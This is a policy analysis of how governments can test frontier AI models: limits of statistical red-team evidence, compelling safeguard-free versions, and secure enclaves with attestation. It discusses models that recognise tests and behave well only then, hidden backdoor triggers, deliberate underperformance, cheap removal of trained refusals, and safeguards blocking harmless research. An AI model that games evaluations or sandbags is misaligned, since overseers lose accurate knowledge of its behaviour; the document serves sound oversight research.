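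Clean results are much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a run of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, that produces no failures. If the model's failure rate must be either 1% or 0.5%, this result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the rate must be either 0.1% or 0.05%, it favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. An official who fears a common failure may therefore need only API access.

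The 3/n rule also requires counting independent trials correctly. If the testers had run 30 tasks 100 times each, and failure depended mostly on the task, they would have had closer to 30 independent trials, with a bound of about 10%. Developers' published results often can't be used directly in the formula. The examples in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) include an OpenAI result from repeated runs of one task and a Google report that counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. A reported failure rate of 0% can't be assessed without the number of trials, and it may have been rounded.

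An attacker, or the model itself, may also try many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that split a dangerous task into steps and start the model from a prepared position at each one. In its example, a model fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure in real use sends the model back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, that number drops to 10.

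### When the bound stops holding

These calculations put an upper bound on the failure rate under test conditions. The bound applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there, which the tests don't check.

Suppose the model recognises 90% of the 3,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in that situation rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all but three trials, the bound is 63%. If it recognises every trial, there is no bound, and another 30,000 like them would not produce one. Kaur adds that combining different tests doesn't solve this problem if the model adopts one strategy whenever it suspects a test, because that strategy shapes all the evidence.

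In the regulator's example, the testers could discard the 900 tasks in which the model mentioned a test. The other 2,100 would give a bound of about 0.14%, but only if the model never suspected a test in them without saying so.

A hidden trigger causes a similar problem. If a phrase that makes the model misbehave occurs in one of every million ordinary tasks, a test of 3,000 tasks has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The average failure rate is also the wrong thing to measure, because an attacker who knows the phrase will use it every time.

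Testing the steps of an attack separately can also hide the danger. In a hypothetical example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a hidden condition acts like a trigger. It is present in 1% of attacks, and the model succeeds at every step when it is present and fails at every step otherwise. Separate tests of two steps would each find a 1% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives a 0.01% chance that the model completes both steps, but the true chance is 1%.

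### Failure in principle and failure in this case

Testers can tell which kind of failure they have by asking what the API test would have shown if the danger were real. If the test would have given the same clean result, API testing can't answer the question in principle. If a longer or better test would probably have exposed the danger, API testing has only failed in this case.

The example record contains both kinds of failure. The bound of 0.1% is too high because the testers ran too few tasks, and running another 27,000 would fix this. The model's suspicion of tests is a failure in principle because more tasks of the same kind would not remove it.

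Testers can show largely on paper that API testing could fail in principle, but they still need evidence that the problem affects the model being tested. For evaluation awareness, that evidence can be hard to get through an API. Apollo Research cites work by Anthropic in which a tool that reads internal activity found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. A regulator that had to prove unspoken awareness before getting access to the model's internal activity would need that access to get the proof. Apollo proposes giving testers this access by default wherever they can reasonably suspect awareness, even if the model rarely mentions it. That goes too far if a general worry about modern models counts as reasonable suspicion. Requiring evidence from the developer's safety report or from the previous version of the model would be fairer, and such evidence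 is usually available.

To show a failure in this case, testers need results, and the most useful evidence is how the score changed as they allowed more tokens or attempts. If the score was still rising when they stopped, they haven't exhausted the method. If it had levelled off, their argument is stronger, but they must also explain why they suspect an ability the model hasn't shown, since the model may not have it.

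Some tests could work in theory but need more trials than testers can run, and a simple calculation can show this in advance. Suppose testers can run at most 100,000 trials and want to distinguish between two possible failure rates, one half the other. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even seeing no failures would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

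### When the developer's replies succeed

A developer may reply that the testers should have used better prompts. That objection is right if the developer's own staff can get more from the model through the same API, which the testers can check by borrowing the staff's prompts and tools for a few days. Skilled attacks can also be far more informative than a long list of fixed questions. Kaur imagines an attack method that works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such attack fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts to lower the odds as much, if a dangerous model failed on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. But better prompts won't find a trigger that nobody can guess, and they help with evaluation awareness only if they make the test realistic enough that the model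 doesn't detect it.

A request for more time succeeds if the testers ran too few trials or their scores were still rising. The developer should then have to show that the extra work can be done in the time available. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, 3,000 attacks on Zero Energy would take about 46,000 hours, so finishing them in four weeks would require running about 70 at once, day and night. A developer that asks for more time but won't raise its rate limits therefore has a weak argument.

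Documents are a good substitute for access when the question is what the company did, such as which data it filtered out of training. They can also replace a test if the company has already run a suitable one and hands over the full transcripts. They don't help if the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, which can happen in the developer's tests as well as the government's. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. The paper also describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, but that is no longer a safe assumption for models that recognise tests.

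### Whether a regulator must fail first

A regulator should not have to try API testing first if it can't answer the question even in principle. Article 74(13) leaves room for this by requiring that other methods be "exhausted or proved insufficient", although a developer could argue that a method hasn't "proved" insufficient until somebody has used it. A legislator who borrows the wording could avoid this dispute by accepting either evidence that API testing was tried and didn't answer the question, or a written explanation of why it wouldn't.

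If API testing might work, the regulator should normally try it, but with a deadline set in advance, such as the tenth day of a 30-day review. The developer could prepare the next level of access in the meantime, so that an inconclusive result doesn't lead to another wait. At the deadline, the testers would submit whatever results they had, and the regulator could move to the next level unless the testers had caused the delay themselves.

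How much proof the regulator needs should also depend on how serious the danger is. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou suggest that the Act's references to necessity may be meant to make authorities match their powers to the risk. Testing a model on the developer's machines is a milder step than the urgent ban that the European Commission can impose on provisional evidence, so it would be odd to demand stronger proof for the test. The comparison is limited, though, because the ban requires evidence of a breach of the Act, and uncertainty about what a model can do is not a breach.

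If written explanations are accepted, regulators may learn to claim every time that API testing fails in principle. One check is to make them state in advance which result from the deeper test would change their decision, and report afterwards whether the test changed it. If white-box tests of several models kept leading to the same decisions as the API tests, regulators would need better evidence the next time they claimed that an API was not enough.

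## Requiring a version without safeguards

Sometimes an API test fails because the model refuses to answer. If an official wants to know whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and the model refuses to discuss nerve agents, another thousand questions will mostly measure how well it refuses. To measure whether it can help, the testers need a version that will try to answer.

### How refusals distort a test

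Testers can easily recognise a flat refusal and leave that question out of the score. But a model tends to refuse the most dangerous questions, and testers learn little about those from its other answers. It may also hold back part of an answer by being vague or skipping a step, which testers can mistake for ignorance.

Even rare refusals can greatly reduce a model's success rate on long tasks. The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps. Suppose a model could complete every step but had a 5% chance of refusing at each, independently of the others. It would finish only 0.95^32, or about 19%, of its attempts. For refusals to end no more than 5% of attempts, the chance of refusing at each step would have to fall to about 0.16%. Tests of a version with "reduced" safeguards may therefore still underestimate a capable model.

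OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions until the company trained it to stop refusing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a similar problem in government use. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix this.

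In summer 2026, some outside safety researchers complained that safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable blocked their experiments, including harmless work on small models. A METR employee wrote that testing only under Fable's safeguards would make it much harder to measure how well models do AI research. These were informal remarks, and at least one researcher doing similar work had no trouble.

### Three demands

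The court describes three layers of protection on commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave as intended, adds safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. The policy is a contract, so it doesn't change what the model can or will do. Testers may need written permission to do things the policy forbids, but they don't need a different model. For the other two layers, an official can make three demands, each more burdensome than the last.

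| Demand | What the developer has to do | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off the filters | Change the settings for the testers' accounts | The model's trained refusals remain |
| Provide a safeguard-free version that already exists | Run that version for the testers and keep it stable | It may be an older snapshot, weaker than the model on sale |
| Train a new safeguard-free version | Prepare examples, train the model and check that its abilities survived | The developer may do the job badly, or without much effort |

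A developer may already have a version without trained refusals, because it saved a snapshot before refusal training or because its own staff needed one for testing. If it has neither, the computing needed to make one may cost little. One tester removed most of Kimi K2.5's refusals for less than $500. A large company would spend more, mainly on staff time. It may also object in principle to making something it considers dangerous.

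Whichever version the testers receive, they should send it a set of harmful requests and count the refusals. They should also run the same ordinary tests on it and on the released model, since a large gap in the scores would suggest that they have an old or damaged version.

### What developers already provide

NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can thoroughly test abilities relevant to national security. NIST doesn't distinguish here between filters and trained refusals, or say how often developers supply an ordinary version instead. The UK's institute tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy with the cyber safeguards off. METR says OpenAI gave it "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

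Developers also relax safeguards for some customers. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes through which security organisations can apply for fewer restrictions on cyber work. Anthropic makes Claude Gov for national security agencies. It has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to giving evaluation teams, as appropriate, the model version with the fewest safety measures. An example is a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to help with any request. Signatories must provide this version only "if it exists", so they don't have to train a new one.

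This record makes it hard for a leading developer to argue that switching off filters, or providing a version its own staff already use, is an excessive burden. It includes no case of a developer training a new version because a government insisted.

### Apple and the FBI

The best-known American dispute over forcing a company to build something was about locked iPhones. In 2015 federal prosecutors asked a New York court to make Apple bypass the passcode on the iPhone of Jun Feng, a suspect in a drug case. They relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. Apple knew how to unlock this older model and had done so, or offered to, under court orders in at least 70 earlier cases.

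In *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (2016), Magistrate Judge Orenstein refused to order Apple to extract data from an iPhone. The government argued that the All Writs Act allowed any order that no other law prohibited. Orenstein disagreed because Congress had considered giving the government this power and had not done so. He also considered Apple's connection to the crime, the burden on the company, and the government's need for its help, and found that none of these justified forcing it to assist. ZwillGen's *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016), a law firm's summary, stresses his objection to making Apple work for the government against its will.

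The government asked a district judge to review the decision, and in April Apple (2016) filed a brief opposing the request. Prosecutors dropped the request later that month, after someone gave them the passcode.

On 16 February 2016 a court in California ordered Apple to write software that would disable security features on a phone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting, so that the FBI could guess the passcode. Apple argued that the All Writs Act did not authorize the order, that the work would take six to ten employees up to four weeks, and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. It also warned that the tool could endanger other iPhones and that more demands would follow. The government replied that the software would work on only one phone and that Apple could keep it and destroy it afterwards.

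No court settled the argument. The day before the March hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it had the data and asked the judge to cancel the order.

The New York request resembles a demand for an existing safeguard-free version, because Apple already had the means to do what the government wanted. The California order is closer to a demand to train a new one. Orenstein's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a US official without a statute would struggle to compel a developer to hand over even an existing version. If there were a statute, much would depend on its wording. The FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 both concern access to systems and materials that a developer already has, so neither is a clear basis for ordering it to make another model.

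### Britain's technical capability notices

British law lets the government order technical changes. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, it can serve a "technical capability notice" that requires a communications company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* explains that the company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one.

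Apple received such a notice in January 2025 about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts a customer's iCloud data with keys Apple doesn't hold. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice required Apple to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable" and give access to data under a warrant. It covered users worldwide. Instead, Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February and said it would never build a backdoor.

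After protests from Washington, the government reportedly replaced the notice with one limited to British users. In October 2025, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears some national security cases, dismissed Apple's first challenge because circumstances had changed. Apple has since brought another, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026 that the government had given Apple a notice. The tribunal has yet to consider whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

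These notices are a poor basis for testing AI models, since they exist to ensure that companies can carry out warrants and similar authorisations. They are more useful as a warning about how a company may respond. Apple withdrew a feature from a whole country rather than comply, and an AI developer could do the same with a model.

However, Apple's main objection would be weaker coming from an AI developer. The notice threatened the security of iCloud users. A test version without safeguards is a separate copy, so customers keep the protected one. The danger is that someone else might get hold of the test copy.

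### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without them.

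The two restrictions existed only in the contract. The California district court found that Anthropic could not enforce them through technology and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Anthropic could therefore have complied without changing the model. But Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) quotes a report that Hegseth wanted to force the company to "tailor its model to the military's needs", which sounds more like retraining.

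The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that under the Act it matters whether the government demands an existing product on new terms or a new product. The Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled first for products a company already sells. It also gives the government broad power to impose conditions on services, which he thinks slightly favours the government in a dispute over contract terms.

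Forced retraining is harder to justify. By default, the Act's regulations let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, and courts are sceptical when an agency claims a vast power based on ambiguous wording. The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Its position would also be stronger than in the iPhone cases, because Congress wrote this law to compel production. Rozenshtein adds that forced retraining would raise unsettled free speech questions.

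On his reasoning, switching off filters for testers looks like supplying the same product on different terms, particularly if the developer already does this for vetted customers. Training a new version looks like making a new product. A version that staff use but customers can't buy falls somewhere between. If compelled to provide it, the developer could object that it doesn't supply that version to anyone, but this would be less convincing if it regularly lends the version to CAISI voluntarily.

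No court has ruled on any of this. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act by the end of that week, when it announced the supply chain designation instead. The Act was due to expire in September 2026, so an official who wants to rely on it would first need to check whether Congress renewed it.

The courts have split over the designation, which the department made under two laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court granted Anthropic judgment on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded the statute. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it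 from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued in the Washington case that Congress requires agencies to consider less intrusive steps first, and that the department could simply have stopped buying from the company. The government's lawyer answered that it had to act quickly.

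On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

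Neither ruling decides whether the government can order a developer to make a version without safeguards, but both affect how freely a company can refuse. Anthropic argues in its petition that the Washington decision exposes American companies to punishment for rejecting the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. This is Anthropic's own description of a case it lost, but a company that depends on federal contracts would be unwise to ignore the risk.

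### Whether EU law covers each demand

The European Commission's implementing regulation bans constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation, but it doesn't mention safeguards.

The ban probably covers filters if the Commission wants to know what the model can do. A filter stands between the testers and the model, so it is a constraint on access in the ordinary meaning of the words, and it impedes the evaluation if it blocks answers the testers need. But if the Commission is investigating whether customers can get past the filter, the testers need it left on.

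Trained refusals are harder to fit into the wording. They are part of the weights, so a developer can argue that they are a property of the model and don't constrain access to it. The developer can also argue that a safeguard-free version has different weights and so is not the model under evaluation. The Commission has a better argument under another clause, which lets it request every level of access that employees have. If a company's own staff used a safeguard-free version to assess the model on sale, the Commission can reasonably ask for that version. Its case would be weaker for an abandoned research version that nobody used for this purpose.

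The Commission's case for ordering a company to train a new version is weak. The ban concerns constraints on access, and nobody can give access to a version that doesn't exist. The Commission could reply that developers must "ensure" suitable access, which may require active work such as building an interface. But an interface gives testers access to the existing model, while training produces a new one.

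The Commission must also show that requiring the developer to supply a version without safeguards is necessary, which will be difficult if its testers can get access to the weights and remove the refusals themselves.

### Letting testers remove the safeguards

If the developer opens its training system to the testers, they can fine-tune the refusals away themselves, which avoids the question of whether a government may compel the company to create a model. The testers also no longer depend on the developer's effort. This matters most when a government fears manipulation, as the Pentagon did, because it then has little reason to rely on a test version that the company trained.

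Fine-tuning has the drawback of requiring deeper access than queries. The developer has to turn off its checks on training data and may reveal something about its training methods. Clumsy fine-tuning can also damage the model, and testers will then underestimate its capabilities. If a model is deliberately underperforming, removing its refusals may not help, as the UK institute's sandbagging game showed.

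The less intrusive option depends on the company. A company that already has a version without safeguards will usually prefer to provide it and keep outsiders away from its training system. Another company may find it easier to open a fine-tuning interface for two weeks than to assign its own engineers to work they object to. An official can let the developer choose, as long as the official specifies the standard the version must meet. For example, the version might have to refuse fewer than 1 in 500 harmful requests from an agreed set and score about as well as the released model on ordinary tests. If the developer's version doesn't meet that standard by the deadline, the testers get fine-tuning access.

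This kind of demand is easier to defend than an order to train a new model, because the company can comply without creating anything. The demand still needs a legal basis for the fine-tuning. In the EU, the Commission can argue that fine-tuning is a form of access to the weights. In Britain and the United States, testers currently need the developer's agreement.

### Leaks and other uses

The added danger of a safeguard-free version depends on what a thief could steal. Someone who steals the weights of an ordinary model can probably strip its refusals cheaply, as the Kimi example suggests, so stealing a safeguard-free copy instead would save them only a little time and money. A tester's login would help a criminal much more, because someone with an ordinary account has to get around the safeguards on every request and may lose the account for trying. The main precautions should therefore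 apply to the testers' accounts.

Securing the accounts doesn't protect the developer from the government itself. CAISI's evaluators can come from across the government, including agencies that would like to use the models they test. The Pentagon dispute shows that the government may strongly want a model without its developer's restrictions, and that the developer can do little to enforce those restrictions after delivery. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude Gov, so it could not have detected a breach of the two restrictions it cared about most. If the government ran a version without safeguards on its own machines, a promise to use it only for tests would be just as hard to check.

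Apple's warning about further demands also applies. By February 2016 the company was contesting about a dozen requests or orders to unlock phones. Once a developer has made a version without safeguards for one government, other governments can ask for it too, and the developer can no longer object that it would have to build one. Deleting the version after the test would restore that objection, but the developer would have to rebuild it if the first government wanted to check its results.

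## Testing inside a secure environment run by the developer

A developer that won't send its weights to a government can let the government's testers work on the developer's own machines. The weights stay where they are, but the testers' questions arrive on machines the developer controls. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that usually either the testers hand over their questions or the developer hands over its weights.

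Testers want to keep their questions secret partly because a developer may train on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. An arrangement with mutual secrecy hides the weights from the testers and the tests from the developer.

### Three kinds of environment

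The simplest secure environment is a supervised room at the developer's offices. Testers leave their phones outside and use a computer that connects only to the model. An employee stays with them and checks any files they take away. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, such as banning wireless connections on outsiders' devices. Testers can use almost any method the developer will allow, including running their own code, but the developer owns the computer and can record everything they type. Supervising the work also takes a long time. The investigators in the UK institute's sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models, which would keep three testers and the employee in the room for two working weeks.

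With a remote interface, testers stay in their own offices and send instructions to the developer's server, such as to run a probe or steer the model during a conversation. The server runs only approved operations and returns the results. The developer has to review combinations of requests as well as single ones, because someone who can feed chosen numbers into one layer and read the output can eventually work out that layer's weights. The developer can still read the testers' questions.

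Confidential computing is the most complex option. Computers routinely encrypt data they store or send, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever runs the machine can then read it. Some newer chips also encrypt data in memory during use, with a key that the chip creates at the start of a session and destroys at the end. Engineers call this protected area of memory a secure enclave. Since people also use "enclave" for any locked-down environment, a government that demands one should specify whether it means this hardware.

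| | Supervised room | Remote interface | Hardware enclave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **What testers can run** | Almost anything the developer allows | Approved operations | Code that both sides approve |
| **Whether the developer can see the tests** | Yes, if it records the computer | Yes | No, if the hardware and software work as intended |
| **How testers check the model** | They watch staff load it and compare its answers with the public version's | They compare its answers with the public version's | Attestation, plus a check against the version on sale |
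| **Who holds the logs** | Developer | Developer | Whoever the parties choose |

### An attested session, step by step

Attestation is a cryptographic proof of which software and which model a machine is running. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model changes its fingerprint. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues describe similar procedures:

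1. **Measure.** As the machine starts, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software before that layer runs, from the basic start-up code to the program that will conduct the test.
2. **Sign.** The chip signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key that never leaves it. The signed report also contains a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data so that only this enclave can read it.
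3. **Verify.** The developer and the testers each check that the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature, that the report is new, and that the fingerprints match the software they agreed to.
4. **Load.** The developer encrypts the weights and the testers encrypt their questions, and both send them to the enclave. The enclave takes a fingerprint of each.
5. **Run.** The agreed program puts the questions to the model. Neither side can log in and watch.
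6. **Release.** The enclave sends the results to whoever the parties chose, with a signed statement that links them to the fingerprints of the model and the test. It then shuts down.

The fingerprint in the third step is useful only if the testers know which software it belongs to. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore recommend software that anyone can rebuild from published source code to get the same fingerprint. The chip's own lowest-level software is secret, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer.

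Protecting both sides' secrets is harder when those secrets include code. A developer may not want testers to read the program that runs its model, and testers may not want to reveal how they score answers. But if neither side can read the other's code, a hidden instruction could copy the weights or the questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list includes ordinary arithmetic but nothing that can send data over a network.

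### What the pilots have shown

The first pilot, in 2024, involved the UK's institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for sharing sensitive data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the partners used the 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins for their secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the partners spent the rest writing the test and getting each side to approve it. Those steps would take much longer with real secrets and lawyers involved.

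In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of their prototype. They ran a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, in an enclave on an ordinary processor because the technology they chose did not support the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run language models.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary processor, in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
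| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, though it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the slowdown and extra cost came from running without a GPU. The enclave set-up cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and would have taken more than seven hours to write 50,000 tokens. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, although other differences in the set-up contributed to the gap. A government that tested a compressed model for dangerous knowledge might therefore underestimate what the original knows.

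Newer GPUs can run enclaves themselves. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller and older models, in an enclave on an Nvidia H100. The non-profit AVERI tested it with unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. The technical report cites a slowdown of less than 5%, but this is a 2023 figure from Nvidia, not a measurement from the pilot.

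Isaac and colleagues write that the method "eliminates" the old compromise, but the technical report is more cautious. The team could not rewrite all of Google's secret code with operations from public libraries alone, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the approved list. Outsiders also could not rebuild one layer of the software to confirm its fingerprint. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped verify the attestation. The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break it, which is less reassuring when the cloud company is also the developer under test. A government should therefore prefer a cloud company with no stake in the result, and verify the attestation itself.

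Size is another obstacle. The pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold them. Trask and colleagues name clusters of sealed GPUs as their next step, but according to the account of the 2024 pilot, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about a model's design. In both 2026 tests, the testers sent questions and judged the answers, so the pilot doesn't show whether probes, steering or long cyberattacks would work as well in an enclave.

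### Whether it is the real model

Attestation shows that the enclave ran weights with a particular fingerprint, but not that customers get the same weights. A dishonest developer could load a weaker or better-behaved model into the enclave, and every signature would still be valid.

For a model already on sale, testers can put harmless questions to both the test version and the public version and compare the answers or, preferably, the output probabilities, which are harder to imitate. It would be more convincing if the machines that serve customers could also produce attestations. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to do this, so a user gets each answer with a proof that it came from a model with a given test result. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* page, Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. For an unreleased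 model, the government can record the fingerprint during the test and require the developer to show on release day that it hasn't changed.

A version without safeguards has different weights, so its fingerprint can't match the released model's. To solve a similar problem with compressed models, Schnabl and colleagues proposed making the compressed copy inside an enclave, which then signs a statement that the copy came from the original. A developer could do the same when removing refusals, by running the agreed training inside the enclave. The testers would then know that the version came from the model they wanted to test, but they would still have to check that the training had worked.

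### Who keeps the logs

Testers working in a supervised room or through a remote interface have to trust the developer's promises about what it logs. With a hardware enclave, they can read the agreed software before the session to see what it records. An enclave would also make it easier to check whether a developer had obeyed a European Commission order to disable logging.

In the 2024 pilot, both sides could see a log of every action in the project. Schnabl and colleagues publish each result, with the fingerprints of the model and the test, in a register that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. A public register would be useful for a public certificate of safety, but a government that doesn't want to disclose which models it tests, or how they scored, would need a private one.

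An enclave that deletes everything when it shuts down also deletes the evidence of any misconduct. The parties can preserve that evidence by having the enclave encrypt the full transcript before exporting it, and giving the key to a neutral third party who decrypts the transcript only if there is a dispute.

### RUSI's framework for matching access to risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has published a guide to the risks of each kind of access, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). It draws on consultations with 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and elsewhere. It rates a risk as high if an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. The table shows some of its ratings.

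| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Reading weights and internal activity | High | Medium | – | High |
| Altering weights or activity | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| The machines that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

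For each risk, Hurel and colleagues suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls. To guard against theft, they recommend hardware enclaves, environments that block exports, session log reviews and staff screening. They make the developer responsible for every technical control and have the developer and tester share most of the others.

The ratings are a sensible starting point for an official deciding which protections to offer, but they are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The work, which Google supported, covers independent testers under contract but not government regulators, so it doesn't address the risk that a government might use a model for its own purposes. Some ratings also depend on the set-up. For example, altering a model is most dangerous if other people use it afterwards, so the tampering risk falls sharply if testers alter a separate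 copy that the developer then deletes.

Some recommended controls conflict with mutual secrecy. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review patterns in testers' queries, since someone could collect a model's answers and train a rival model on them. A developer that can't read the queries can't do this review, but it can still limit the number of queries and how much data leaves the environment.

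### Capping how much data can leave

A limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if a tester is dishonest or a thief takes over the tester's account. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. If at most 1 gigabyte can leave the environment each day, leaking a complete copy would take at least 1,000 days. In a 30-day test, a thief would get at most 3% of the weights.

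| What someone tries to take out | Approximate size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 1,000 days |
| The same weights compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 500 days |
| A model with 100 billion weights | 100 gigabytes | 100 days |
| The full text of a 50-million-token test run | 200 megabytes | 5 hours |
| A working attack program that the model wrote | 10 kilobytes | 1 second |

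The cap has to apply to the whole environment, because ten accounts with a gigabyte each would cut 1,000 days to 100. It also has to cover every route out, including drives that people carry out of the building.

A cap of this size hinders some white-box work. Suppose each of a model's 100 layers produces 10,000 numbers for every token, at two bytes each. That is 2 megabytes per token, so a gigabyte would hold the complete internal activity for 500 tokens, about a page of text. Testers would have to run their probes inside the environment and take out only the scores. Because scores are very small, the developer could then set a much lower cap.

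But no practical cap on outgoing data stops small secrets from leaving. A description of how the company trained the model, or of a trick that defeats its filters, might fit in an email. A gigabyte of text is also about 250 million tokens, which is a lot of material for training a rival model. The cap doesn't prevent misuse inside the environment either, because a tester who asks a model without safeguards for help with a cyberattack needs to take out only the answer.

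### Flaws, restricted tools and cost

Enclaves have had security flaws for as long as they have existed. Researchers have extracted secrets by measuring how long a chip takes to do its work or by interfering with its memory. Manufacturers fix the flaws they learn about, and testers can refuse to use a machine without the latest fixes. When the developer hosts the enclave, these flaws mainly threaten the government, because the developer already has the weights and physical possession of the machine that holds the government's questions. A government with highly classified tests may reasonably decide that this arrangement isn't safe enough.

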